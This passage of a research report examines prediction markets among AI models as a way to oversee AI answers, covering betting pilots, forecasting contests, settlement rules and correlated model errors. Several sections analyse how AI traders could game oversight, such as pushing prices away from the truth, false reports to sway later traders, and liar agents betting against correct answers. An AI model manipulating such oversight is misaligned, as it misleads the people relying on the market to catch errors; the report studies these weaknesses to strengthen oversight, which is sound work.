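In nine runs, the predicting models just said yes or no. In another nine, they started with a million coins and staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction, at even odds. Each run had four rounds of 25 questions, and after every round the models learned which predictions had been correct. Each set of nine runs produced 5,400 predictions.

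The betting models were right 81.5% of the time and the others 79.1%. With so few runs, a gap of that size could easily be chance (p = .089). The betting models improved by 12.0 percentage points between the first round and the last, compared with 2.9 for the others, but they had started 4.1 points behind. In the last round, they were right 87.2% of the time and the others 82.3%.

A simple rule would have done better overall. Four of the answering models were right on at least 90% of questions, and the other two on 38% and 22%. Always betting on the strong four and against the weak two would have been correct about 86% of the time, without reading the questions. Much of what the predicting models learned was probably this rule. But the rule can't identify which answers from a good model are wrong, which is usually what a supervisor wants to know.

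Todasco was more interested in the size of the bets:

| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Above 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

The models seem to have staked more when they had better reason to be confident, though timing may explain some of the pattern. A model's total stakes across the 150 predictions in a round could not exceed its current balance, so the average bet in the first round was at most about 6,700 coins. By the start of the fourth, the average balance was 4.3 million, which allowed an average bet of up to about 29,000. The models were also more accurate by then, so large bets would have won more often even if the models had spread their money evenly within each round. Timing can't easily explain why 168 of the 170 largest bets won, because no round came close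 to that accuracy overall.

Even so, the stakes are not probabilities. At even odds, a model that is 75% sure expects to make half a coin for every coin it stakes. If it cares only about expected winnings, it has a reason to stake as much as the spending limit allows. It would stake less only if it disliked risk. In an LMSR market, the model would instead stop buying when the price reached its estimate.

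The pilot had no market price and the models didn't trade with each other, but it does suggest some practical precautions for a real market. In three runs a model overspent its balance by about 0.2%, so the operator should enforce budgets in code. In another run, Qwen staked only one coin on each prediction in the first round, and a trader that bets so little would barely move the price.

### How good are AI forecasters at real events?

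The best AI forecasters now predict public events about as well as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest contest between AI systems ("bots") and professional forecasters, run by the forecasting site Metaculus. The ten best bots, combined into a team, scored 0.26 points per question below a team of ten professionals, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20.03 points per question.

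On a yes-or-no question, this score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of one team's probability for the actual outcome to the other's. A trader in an LMSR market with *b* = 100 would earn the same amount by moving the price from the second team's forecast to the first's. In summer 2026, a trader who moved each price from the professionals' forecast to the bots' would have lost about a quarter of a coin per question, compared with about 20 coins per question a year earlier.

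The professionals still have some advantage individually, since four of the ten beat every bot. Even a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the professionals.

Other contests had similar results. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, notes that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup in late August, while the contest was still running. (De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the bots.) In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relied on a statistical extrapolation.

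Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that result, partly because AI systems rely on existing market prices. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake, but its objection is relevant to oversight. Some ForecastBench questions come from sites such as Polymarket, where a price already exists. Models that have to set the price themselves would have no existing price to copy.

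They would also have less to look up. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a commercial system spent five minutes on a question about the common cold and cited 212 sources. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested models without search on resolved Polymarket questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. Four Claude models from 2025 scored between 0.183 and 0.192 on the more recent questions. Always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.216. These models are older than the best bots in the summer contest, so search probably explains only part of the difference.

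### From events to verdicts

A trader betting on a judge's verdict on a new proof won't find the answer in the news. It can study the proof, which may be enough to find an error, but it must then predict whether this judge will recognise the error once somebody explains it, a skill that forecasting contests don't test.

Hubinger's predictor must also allow for arguments that nobody will present. This resembles a conditional forecast, a prediction of what will happen if some other event occurs first. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that they expect gradual improvement, but that AI systems still trail the top superforecasters on these questions. A better measurement is some months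 away.

The institute is using a computer strategy game, *Freeciv*, for a related problem. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see how the outcome differs. A human judge can't unread an argument, so the same experiment on verdicts needs many judges. Researchers can restart a model judge as often as they like, which makes it a tempting substitute for human judges despite the differences that *Judge AI* found.

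The shortage of verdicts also matters for training. Event forecasters can learn from thousands of resolved questions, and Todasco's betting models improved by 12 points after seeing the results of only three rounds. A considered verdict, though, may take a person hours of reading.

Researchers could still run a small direct test. They could ask people for a first opinion, have models forecast each person's final opinion, and then let the people read arguments from both sides until their views settle. The forecasts would have to be more accurate than assuming that nobody changes their mind. That assumption can be hard to beat, since even the model judges in *Jagged Judges* mostly kept their verdicts when mildly challenged.

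## Who settles the bet when nobody can check the answer?

An oversight market might have to settle bets on thousands of answers. How it settles them determines whether the price forecasts the fact itself, a judge's verdict, or what other traders will say.

Take the contract on the children's pictures again, and the trader who knows that 31 is wrong but gives the judge only an 80% chance of noticing. Suppose it also expects the traders who come after it to be copies of the model that made the slip, who will leave the price at 0.30 whatever it does. With an LMSR at *b* = 100 and an opening price of 0.50, its best trade depends on the rule for settling:

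| What the contract pays | Best price to aim for | Expected profit | Expected profit from moving the price to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if 31 really is wrong | As near 1 as possible | Almost 69 | 68 |
| 1 if the judge rules it wrong | 0.80 | 19 | −24 |
| The closing price | 0.30 | 8 | −253 |

The trader knows the same thing in every row, but in the last one it makes money by pushing the price away from the truth. The operator would need an answer key to get the result in the first row.

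### A person rules on every question

Commercial exchanges mostly pay people to settle bets. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes two arrangements. At Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, staff check each outcome against sources named in advance, and a committee handles the ambiguous ones. Polymarket uses a system called UMA, in which a proposed answer stands unless somebody disputes it within a set period, which ranges from two hours to two days. People dispute only about 1.5% of proposals, and those go to a vote among holders of UMA's digital token that takes another two to four days.

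People in a vote like this may not report their own opinions. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets, explains that such systems reward people who voted for the winning answer, while the others get no reward and may lose some of their tokens. A voter who expects to be in the minority therefore has a reason to vote against the evidence. The result is then closer to the last row of the table than to the human verdict the operator wanted.

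A judge on a fixed salary doesn't have this problem. This arrangement also requires the least from traders, who only need to predict the judge's decisions. But if each answer takes two hours to judge, the operator needs 20,000 hours of work for 10,000 answers, or about ten people working full time for a year.

### A person rules on a random few

The operator can instead send a random sample of questions to the judge and raise the payments on those to compensate for the questions left out. Suppose the judge rules on 2% of questions, which cuts the judge's work from 20,000 hours to 400. Gains and losses on those questions are 50 times as large, and no money changes hands on the other 98%. Since 0.02 × 50 = 1, the expected payment is the same as before. A trader that cares only about expected money should trade exactly as if the judge ruled on everything, provided it can't tell which questions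 the judge will see.

But the risk grows a lot. In the pictures trade, the trader gained 47 if the judge ruled the answer wrong and lost 92 otherwise. With audits, the trader has a 1.6% chance of gaining 2,350, a 0.4% chance of losing 4,581, and a 98% chance of neither gaining nor losing anything. The expected profit is still 19, but the standard deviation rises from 55 to 415. Over a thousand independent trades like this, the trader would expect to make about 19,300, with a standard deviation of 13,100. If the judge ruled on every question, the standard deviation over those thousand trades would be 1,750.

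The operator also has to be able to collect large losses. A trader with only 92 in its account can win 2,350 but can't pay a loss of 4,581. If the operator writes off the difference, a trader that has no information, and so puts the chance of a "wrong" ruling at 0.50, has an expected gain of 23 from pushing the price to 0.80. With full payment, the same trade has an expected loss of 22. So the operator must either demand 50 times the usual deposit or keep trades small.

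*[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* reports a small trial of this idea with people. Forecasters predicted what one researcher, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, would conclude about claims such as "Pre-Industrial Britain had a legal climate more favorable to industrialization than continental Europe". She then evaluated a random subset of the claims. Forecasters from the organisers' network did about as well as someone who always gives the right answer a 70% probability, while crowdworkers hired online did about as well as someone who always gives it 5%.

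Money spent on the better group produced 72% as much value as paying Van Nostrand directly. The organisers argue that the method could become cheaper because they can make the sample as small as they like, while her own work gets no cheaper. She had also read some of the forecasters' comments before she ruled, which may have drawn her verdicts towards their predictions.

For questions outside the sample, the price predicts what the judge would have said. The prediction is useful only if the judge could reach a sensible verdict given enough time, so auditing doesn't help with a proof that no person can follow.

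### The last trader stands in for the truth

For questions like that, a later trader's forecast could settle the earlier ones, since whoever comes last has seen everybody else's forecasts and should know the most. A design presented at EC'25, a conference on economics and computation, turns this into a "self-resolving" market:

1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all earlier forecasts and posts a new one.
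2. After every forecast, the operator closes the market with a small fixed probability.
3. The last forecast takes the place of the outcome. The operator pays each earlier trader for how much closer it moved the forecast to that value.
4. The last *k* traders before the close get a flat fee instead.

*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), a research agenda, points out that the last trader in this design is extremely powerful. The random closing time guards against this, because no trader can know they are last until it is too late to exploit the position.

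If a trader moves the forecast from *p* to *q* and the last trader says *r*, the payment is:

r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is a reduction in cross-entropy, measured against the last forecast. The predictor's loss in Hubinger's scheme uses the same measure of error, but against the judge's opinion. A trader who moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 when the last trader says 0.8 earns 0.8 ln 1.4 + 0.2 ln 0.6, or about 0.17. Moving it to 0.8 would have earned 0.19, and moving it to 0.95 only 0.05. An operator can run the same market as a shop with an LMSR, where each contract pays *r* at the end instead of 0 or 1.

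So a trader should report the forecast it expects the last trader to make. The designers argue that this is honest because the expected forecast equals the trader's own belief, as long as the last trader will know everything the earlier trader knows and more. A trader who believes the probability is 0.7 may think new information will move the last forecast up or down, but must expect it to be 0.7 on average, because a trader who expected 0.8 on average would already believe 0.8.

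A trader can, however, influence the forecast that determines its payment. Suppose the market stands at 0.50 and a trader's private clue would put the probability at either 0.49 or 0.99. The trader gets the clue for 0.49, and only one more trader, with very weak information, will report after it. An honest report earns practically nothing, but a false report of 0.99 earns 0.64 because it leads the next trader to report about 0.99 as well.

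### How many traders have to come after

The remedy is to score a trader only against somebody at least *k* places later, with *k* large enough for the others' clues to drown out a lie. The operator first picks a tolerance ε, the largest acceptable gap between what a trader believes and what it expects the last trader to say. Then:

k ≥ ln(A/ε) / (−ln B), with A = ¼ [(1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)]

Here η is the lowest probability that any clue can have. B measures how little a clue reveals, from 0 for a decisive clue to 1 for a worthless one. It is the sum, over all possible clues, of the square root of the product of the clue's probability when the answer is yes and its probability when the answer is no.

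A clue that points the right way 70% of the time gives A = 0.476 and B = 0.917. For a tolerance of 0.01, the formula then asks for 45 later traders:

| How often each clue is right | Later traders needed (*k*) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 149 |
| 70% | 45 |
| 90% | 11 |

These numbers are conservative. If a clue can only be yes or no, a trader can lie in only one way, and six later traders are enough to meet the designers' stricter condition for full honesty in every row of the table. Clues with finer gradations allow small exaggerations, so more later traders are needed.

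Closing the market at random also makes the operator pay for many unscored forecasts. To have about *T* traders paid by score, the designers suggest closing the market with probability 1/(T + k) after each forecast. For *T* = 10 and *k* = 45, that is 1 in 55. The market then lasts for 55 forecasts on average, but the length varies widely, and 56% of markets would close within the first 45. Everyone in those markets would get the flat fee. Each trader still has a reason to be careful, since nobody knows when the market will close. The operator could avoid paying for so many unscored forecasts by finishing every market with *k* forecasters it already trusts, if it has them.

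The table also depends on the clues being conditionally independent. In the pictures example, this means that once you know whether 31 is wrong, learning that one trader caught the slip doesn't help you predict whether another did. If forty-five copies of a model all misread the third count, they provide only one clue between them. In this market, shared errors also weaken the incentive to be honest, because later traders have no new information to correct a lie with.

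The proofs also require that all traders start from the same probabilities, that each can infer the clue behind another's forecast, and that none has side payments or other stakes in the result. *Carroll Mechanisms* adds that the scheme would be tricky to run with open entry. The designers leave experiments to others.

### Does this reward guessing the crowd?

The usual worry about such markets comes from John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a contest in which people anticipate "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be". Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, take the worry seriously but doubt that it will come true. They argue that traders who want to agree need something to agree on, and the question itself is the only thing they can be sure they have all noticed, so a convention of simply answering it should arise.

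They tested this with six people and twenty small markets. Each market asked for the share of black balls in an urn, and the traders saw five random draws from it. Ten ordinary markets paid according to the true share, and ten self-resolving markets paid according to the closing price. All of them closed at a random moment. The average squared error was 0.012 in the self-resolving markets and 0.033 in the ordinary ones.

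Almost all of that difference comes from a single round, in which the ordinary market closed at 72% and the true share was 28%. Without that round, the averages are 0.013 and 0.014. This is still a good result for self-resolving markets, which only have to match ordinary ones. In a follow-up experiment, *Self-resolving Information Markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij again found the average accuracy of the two kinds of market practically equivalent.

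People also did well when their pay depended directly on other forecasters' predictions. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, split forecasters into groups and paid them for predicting the other group's median forecast. These forecasters were as accurate as those paid according to real outcomes, and both were more accurate than people with no such incentive.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail. Suppose three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could agree on 500 million after serious modelling, on 100 million after a quick search, or on zero with no work, and once they agree, nobody gains by changing their answer. If Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group always does the work, only the careful answer can win. In the self-resolving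 market, by contrast, if every trader repeats the opening price, the scored traders all earn zero because nobody has improved on it.

Private knowledge is a harder problem for Karger and colleagues' method. A forecaster who has read a useful article in an obscure language should ignore it if the other group hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But 50 copies of one model that search in the same way might all miss it.

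In the self-resolving market, later traders see the informed trader's forecast and can adopt it. But they see only a number, and they have to believe there is a good reason behind it. The trader in the pictures example expected them not to believe this, so it did best by pushing the price down to 0.30.

None of the urn traders had a reason to think the others were all making the same mistake, and Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams didn't test attempts at manipulation. Their argument that traders have only the question in common is also weaker for language models. Copies of one model also share habits and blind spots, so they may predict each other's answer more easily than the right one.

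Letting the judge settle a random share of questions should help, but very little at ordinary stakes. If the judge rules on 2% of questions and the last forecast settles the rest, a trader who expects 0.30 from the crowd and 0.80 from the judge would aim for 0.98 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.31. With payments 50 times larger on the judged questions, it would aim for 0.55, which predicts neither the crowd nor the judge. To get a forecast of 0.80, the operator would have to stop paying on the crowd's forecast altogether.

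### Traders hand in the evidence

The trader who redid the addition can push the price to 0.99, but nobody can see the 41 from the price alone. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market that pays for evidence as well as for bets, and can use the evidence to settle the bets.

Their main example is a market on which of several models is best at a task. Each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer. The market closes once it has a set number of pieces, *K*, and the operator calculates the share of questions each model got right. A lottery then picks the winner, with each model's chance proportional to e^(share/τ). The lower the "temperature" τ, the more a higher share helps.

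The lottery is there because a trader who has bet on a model might hold back the questions it fails. Say model A gets 70 of 100 questions right and model B gets 50, and one trader holds ten of the questions:

| Temperature τ | A's chance of winning | Most that withholding could change a model's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

(The last column uses Hossain and colleagues' general bound, so the real effect may be smaller.) A temperature high enough to make withholding pointless also makes the result close to a coin flip. At τ = 1, A's chance would be only 0.73 even if it got every question right and B got none, so the operator can learn little from the price about how much better A is. Hossain and colleagues answer that the operator can ignore the lottery and look at the evidence, which should be complete if traders had no reason to hide any of it.

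Traders also earn money directly for providing evidence. The market maker lowers *b* as good evidence comes in, and the contributor's expected reward is the size of the drop times the market's uncertainty, which is −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) at price *q*. Evidence that lowers *b* from 100 to 90 earns an expected 6.9 when the price is 0.50 but about 2.0 when it is 0.95. Under the scoring-rule version, a trader can collect this reward without taking a position and can't lose money by doing so.

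Somebody still has to check the evidence. Hossain and colleagues reject peer prediction (paying participants according to how their reports relate to others' reports) because the people vouching for evidence may have bets of their own. Instead, they have a language model accept or reject each piece. Anyone who disagrees can stake money and write a counter-argument, and the same model then decides again. The challenger gets the stake back with a small reward if the decision changes, and loses it otherwise. Hossain and colleagues admit that the model remains a central point of failure.

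So the scheme replaces one hard question with many smaller ones, which helps if they are easier to check, as "13 + 28 = 41" is. But the lottery counts every piece of evidence equally, which suits comparing models better than finding errors. If traders submit 99 sound steps of a proof and one fatal mistake, then at τ = 1 the market would rule the proof correct with probability 0.73. An operator checking proofs would need a rule that one confirmed error is enough to reject a proof.

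Traders in this market don't need conditionally independent clues to have a reason to be honest. But their evidence must differ, because the operator is supposed to pay nothing for duplicates, and it must be able to persuade the checking model. A trader with a correct hunch and no way to support it can still bet, but someone else must provide the evidence that settles the bet.

### A panel of models decides

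The cheapest judge is one or more other models. Kota tested this on 1,189 Kalshi questions with known outcomes. Three models (GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B) each read the same search results and decided whether the event had happened. The results tables list GPT-4o instead of GPT-5 Nano, so it isn't clear which of the two took part.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.42% |
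| Majority of three | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after reading each other's reasoning | 76.11% |

The weighted vote got just 12 more questions right than the best single model. If the three models' mistakes had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time, but the models often failed on the same questions.

Only 88 of the 3,567 individual answers changed during the discussion, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. The models in that arm must therefore have been right only about 76% of the time before they read each other's reasoning, compared with 82% in the other arm. These counts don't support Kota's explanation that the result after discussion was poor because confident models talked others out of correct answers. Something else, perhaps the different prompts, probably caused most of the gap between the arms.

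The more useful result is about when to call a person:

| The three models' answers | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, high confidence | 563 | 97.87% |
| Unanimous, lower confidence | 415 | 75.42% |
| Split two to one | 211 | 57.82% |

A panel could settle the questions in the first row, 47% of the total, and leave the rest to people. Kota set the cutoff between high and lower confidence at the median for these same questions, so results on a new set might be a little worse.

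Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that all the models share. One question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid. The right answer was yes, and the sources implied cuts of about $825 billion. All three models noticed the $825 billion figure but still answered no, because no source confirmed that a bill had become law.

In Kota's test, the models looked up events that had already happened. A panel ruling on a new proof would have no news reports to read, and its unanimous answers might be much less reliable. It would also need members whose mistakes differ from each other's and from the traders'. If copies of the same model trade and sit on the panel, a trader can forecast the verdict very well from its own first impression, even when that impression is wrong. *SoK* warns of feedback loops when AI systems write the news,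 trade on it and settle the bets.

Random audits by people would give some protection, but not much at a rate of 2%. The panel got 12 of the 563 unanimous, high-confidence questions wrong. A 2% audit would check about 11 of the 563, and nearly four times out of five it would find none of the mistakes.

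## How many independent traders are needed?

Kota's panel of three models beat its best member by only half a percentage point, because the three often failed on the same questions. Shared mistakes among traders weaken a market in the same way. The effective number of traders measures this effect as the number of fully independent traders who would provide as much information as the actual crowd.

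### The formula and its ceiling

Each trader gets a mark of 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one. The error correlation, ρ, is the ordinary correlation between two traders' marks. At ρ = 0, one trader being wrong doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong, while at ρ = 1, both are wrong on exactly the same questions.

Suppose each trader is wrong with probability *e*, and every pair has the same ρ. A single trader's mark then has a variance of e(1 − e). The sum of N marks contains N of these variances, plus N(N − 1) covariances of ρe(1 − e) each. Dividing the total by N² gives the variance of the crowd's average, which *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) writes in this form:

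e(1 − e)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

A crowd of M independent traders would have a variance of e(1 − e)/M. The two crowds are equally reliable when

M = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

This M is the effective number, and it approaches 1/ρ as N grows but never reaches it. For votes, *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces the correction to Boland in 1989 and Ladha in 1992.

| ρ | 5 traders count as | 10 traders | 40 traders | Ceiling |
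|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.40 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.20 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.10 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 10 |

A group of traders can match five independent traders only if ρ is below 0.20, and the number needed rises steeply as ρ approaches that limit. The group needs 9 traders at ρ = 0.10, 17 at 0.15 and 81 at 0.19.

### Why copies of one model fail together

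Two copies of a model can answer questions separately, with some randomness in each answer, and still make strongly correlated errors, because some questions are harder for that model than others.

A model might answer correctly 90% of the time on seven questions out of ten, and 20% of the time on the other three. One copy would then get 69% of questions right. A vote among a thousand copies would get the seven easier questions right almost every time and the three harder ones wrong almost every time, so it would score about 70%. The copies' errors have a correlation of 0.48, which caps the effective number of independent traders at about 2.1. A vote among a thousand independent traders with the same 69% accuracy would almost never be wrong.

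*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* proves that, in general, a vote among many copies of a model is right on the questions where the model's most common answer is correct. The vote can therefore be less accurate than a single copy. Suppose the model is always right on half the questions and right 45% of the time on the rest, where one wrong answer is more common. One copy scores 72.5%, and a large vote scores 50%.

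*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyzes a standard statistical model in which every pair of AI models has the same positive correlation. It proves that the error rate then stays above a fixed floor however many AI models an operator adds, even if the operator combines their answers in the best possible way.

### Ten Llamas in a market

The main test of this in an actual market is an experiment by Begin and colleagues in which ten agents traded in an LMSR market. All ten were copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Each question came from TruthfulQA and offered one correct and one wrong answer. The agents traded in random order and saw the current price before each bet.

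The correlation between honest agents was 0.70, so the ten counted as 1.4. The market was right on 67.6% of questions, give or take 5.2 points, while a single agent answering alone was right on 70.2%. With an interval that wide, the market may be no worse than the single agent, but nothing suggests that it is better. More agents didn't help either:

| Agents | Market accuracy | Effective number |
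|---|---|---|
| 1 (no market) | 70.2% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 67.6% | 1.41 |
| 10 | 68.0% | 1.45 |
| 20 | 66.0% | 1.43 |
| 40 | 69.6% | 1.48 |

(The paper's main text gives 67.6% for ten honest agents and its appendix gives 68.0%. The 67.6% also appears as the result with one dishonest agent, so one of the two entries may be a slip.)

The agents might have been imitating each other, since they could see the price, but that can't fully explain their correlation. Copies of Llama that answered alone still had a correlation of 0.59, and ten such copies would count as 1.6 independent traders.

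Several features of the experiment limit how far its results generalise. Models trained on human writing may share more errors on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, than on other questions. Every question had only two answers. The agents followed a rule of thumb for betting instead of maximising their expected profit, and they reported 90% to 100% confidence whether or not they were accurate.

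The formula comes from survey sampling, and Begin and colleagues didn't derive it from market prices. It gives every trader's answer equal weight, whereas a price also depends on how much money each trader has. The best evidence that the formula is relevant to markets is that the effective number of independent traders and the accuracy both stayed flat as the market grew eightfold.

### What preference training does

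Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to one stage of training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it on example answers, and then on pairs of answers in which a person or another model preferred one to the other. One common method for this last stage is direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answers more likely. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same models from before and after DPO:

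| Model | ρ before | ρ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton's Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

Their explanation is that DPO concentrates a model's answers on the kind raters like best, so separate copies give the same answer more often. Pre-training also produces some correlation. A Llama model with no later training had a ρ of 0.36.

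The Princeton result is the most dramatic but the least convincing, because a model that is right 54.3% of the time on two-way questions is mostly guessing, and guesses produce scattered errors. As Begin and colleagues point out, DPO must have caused the change, since both versions started from identical weights. But some of the change could come from the model guessing less. The smaller Tulu model is better evidence because its correlation rose by 0.24 while its accuracy barely changed.

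Traders without preference training wouldn't necessarily be better, even if they were fully independent. Before preference training, the larger Tulu model was right 67.9% of the time, and three fully independent traders with that accuracy would be right 75.7% of the time by majority vote. A single copy of the model after preference training is right 78.1% of the time.

### Making the traders differ

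The simplest way to make copies of a model disagree is to raise the temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama's error correlation was 0.85. At 1.0 it was 0.54, with accuracy about two points lower. At 1.5 it fell to 0.21, which makes ten agents equivalent to 3.4 independent ones, but mainly because the extra randomness added new errors, and accuracy dropped to 61.9%. Three independent traders with that accuracy would reach about 67.5% by majority vote, which is less than Llama's 71.2% at a temperature of 0.3.

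Begin and colleagues also ran markets in which the ten agents had a spread of temperatures, or in which each agent had a different role, such as sceptic, Bayesian or domain expert:

| Ten Llama agents | ρ | Effective number | Market accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | 0.60 | 1.57 | 70.4% |
| Different temperatures | 0.45 | 1.99 | 66.0% |
| Different roles | 0.44 | 2.05 | 73.2% |

Roles look like the better choice, since they require only a few words in each prompt. But the 2.8-point gain is well within the margin of error, so the safe conclusion is that roles reduced the correlation without visible harm.

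Using different models reduced the correlation a little further. Across four small models from different developers, the average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Begin and colleagues calculate from the second figure that ten traders would count as 2.2 independent ones, but that requires ten different models. In a market of five Llamas and five copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, 20 of the 45 pairs would still be copies of the same model. The paper's averages give that market a mean correlation of about 0.49, equivalent to 1.9 independent traders. The paper gives no accuracy for a mixed market, so it is unknown whether the extra half a trader improves the price.

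Adding new model families can, however, raise the effective number of traders above 1/ρ. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) cautions that 1/ρ is a limit only when all pairs are about equally correlated. Suppose a market has ten identical copies of each of five models, and the five models' errors are uncorrelated with each other. The average ρ is 0.18, the fifty traders count as 5 independent ones, and the formula suggests that the total can never exceed 5.4. Yet adding ten copies of a sixth unrelated model would bring it to 6. It is difficult, though, to find a sixth model whose errors are unrelated to those of the other five.

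### Adding liars

A market might still be useful if it coped well with dishonest traders. Begin and colleagues told some of the ten agents to identify the truth and bet against it, and compared the market with a form of debate in which all ten agents participate. Each agent answers with a short reason, reads the others' answers and reasons, and then answers again. (This differs from the two-sided debate before a judge that most oversight proposals have in mind.)

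| Liars among ten agents | Market | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

With one liar, debate did better than both the market and a single agent, which scored 70.2%. Honest agents can apparently use each other's reasons in a way that they can't use a price. With nine liars, most of the arguments were false, and debate did worse than chance.

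Surprisingly, a market with nine liars was right 59.6% of the time. The honest agent's winnings carried over from question to question, which may have given it more influence as the liars lost money. The liars also lied inconsistently. If each had reliably picked the opposite of what an honest copy would say, the correlation between liars' errors and honest agents' errors would have been about −0.70, but it was −0.33. A more capable model would probably lie more consistently, so the market's advantage here might not last.

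In a second set of runs, a liar skipped its bet whenever the price of the true answer was above a threshold. With the threshold at 0.65, liars skipped about 45% of their bets. Market accuracy rose from 55.2% to 77.2% with eight liars, and from 58.4% to 75.2% with nine. Begin and colleagues call this self-deterrence and argue that overturning a market that strongly favors one answer costs too much.

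This interpretation is hard to accept, because the liars didn't choose to stay out. A program applied the rule, using the answer key to know which price to check. It removed the liars only from markets where the price already favoured the true answer, so accuracy was bound to improve. A liar with some outside reason to deceive the operator could also have afforded to overturn such a price. Each agent started with $100, and at *b* = 100, pushing the true answer down to 0.50 costs $26 from 0.65 and $59 from 0.90.

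### Larger and newer models

The evidence so far suggests that small models don't share errors simply because they know too little, so better models would not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions, and measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random picks. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

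Models that shared a developer or an architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even when their developers and architectures differed. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

These percentages can't go into the formula, because agreement on wrong answers isn't the same as ρ. In a yes-or-no market, any two traders who are both wrong have given the same answer, so the measure would always be 100%. The relevant measure there is how often they are wrong on the same questions.

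Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured that directly for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and the correct label was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average ρ was 0.39, nearly the same as between Begin and colleagues' small models. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same average ρ could not raise that number above 2.6.

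On three other tasks, the same nine models were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent models. Changing the wording and raising the temperature made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the effective number to 1.9. Each of the three most correlated pairs came from different developers, and Claude and Gemini were the most correlated, so using models from several companies did not guarantee variety.

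The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the main task's items, and its best judge was right on 71.8%. On two of the other tasks, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points. An operator would need an answer key to know which judge is best. But methods that weighted the judges by their measured accuracy barely improved on a simple majority.

People did better by the same measure. Ten human labels per item were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent labels, which implies correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. This comparison favors people because the human majority defined the correct answer. If most people misread an item in the same way, their misreading counts as correct, and a model that reads it properly is marked wrong.

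The models Kohli tested are also a generation or more behind the best models of late 2026. The trend Kim and colleagues found suggests that newer models would be more correlated, and repeating the same test on them would be an inexpensive way to check.

### How many people does a market need?

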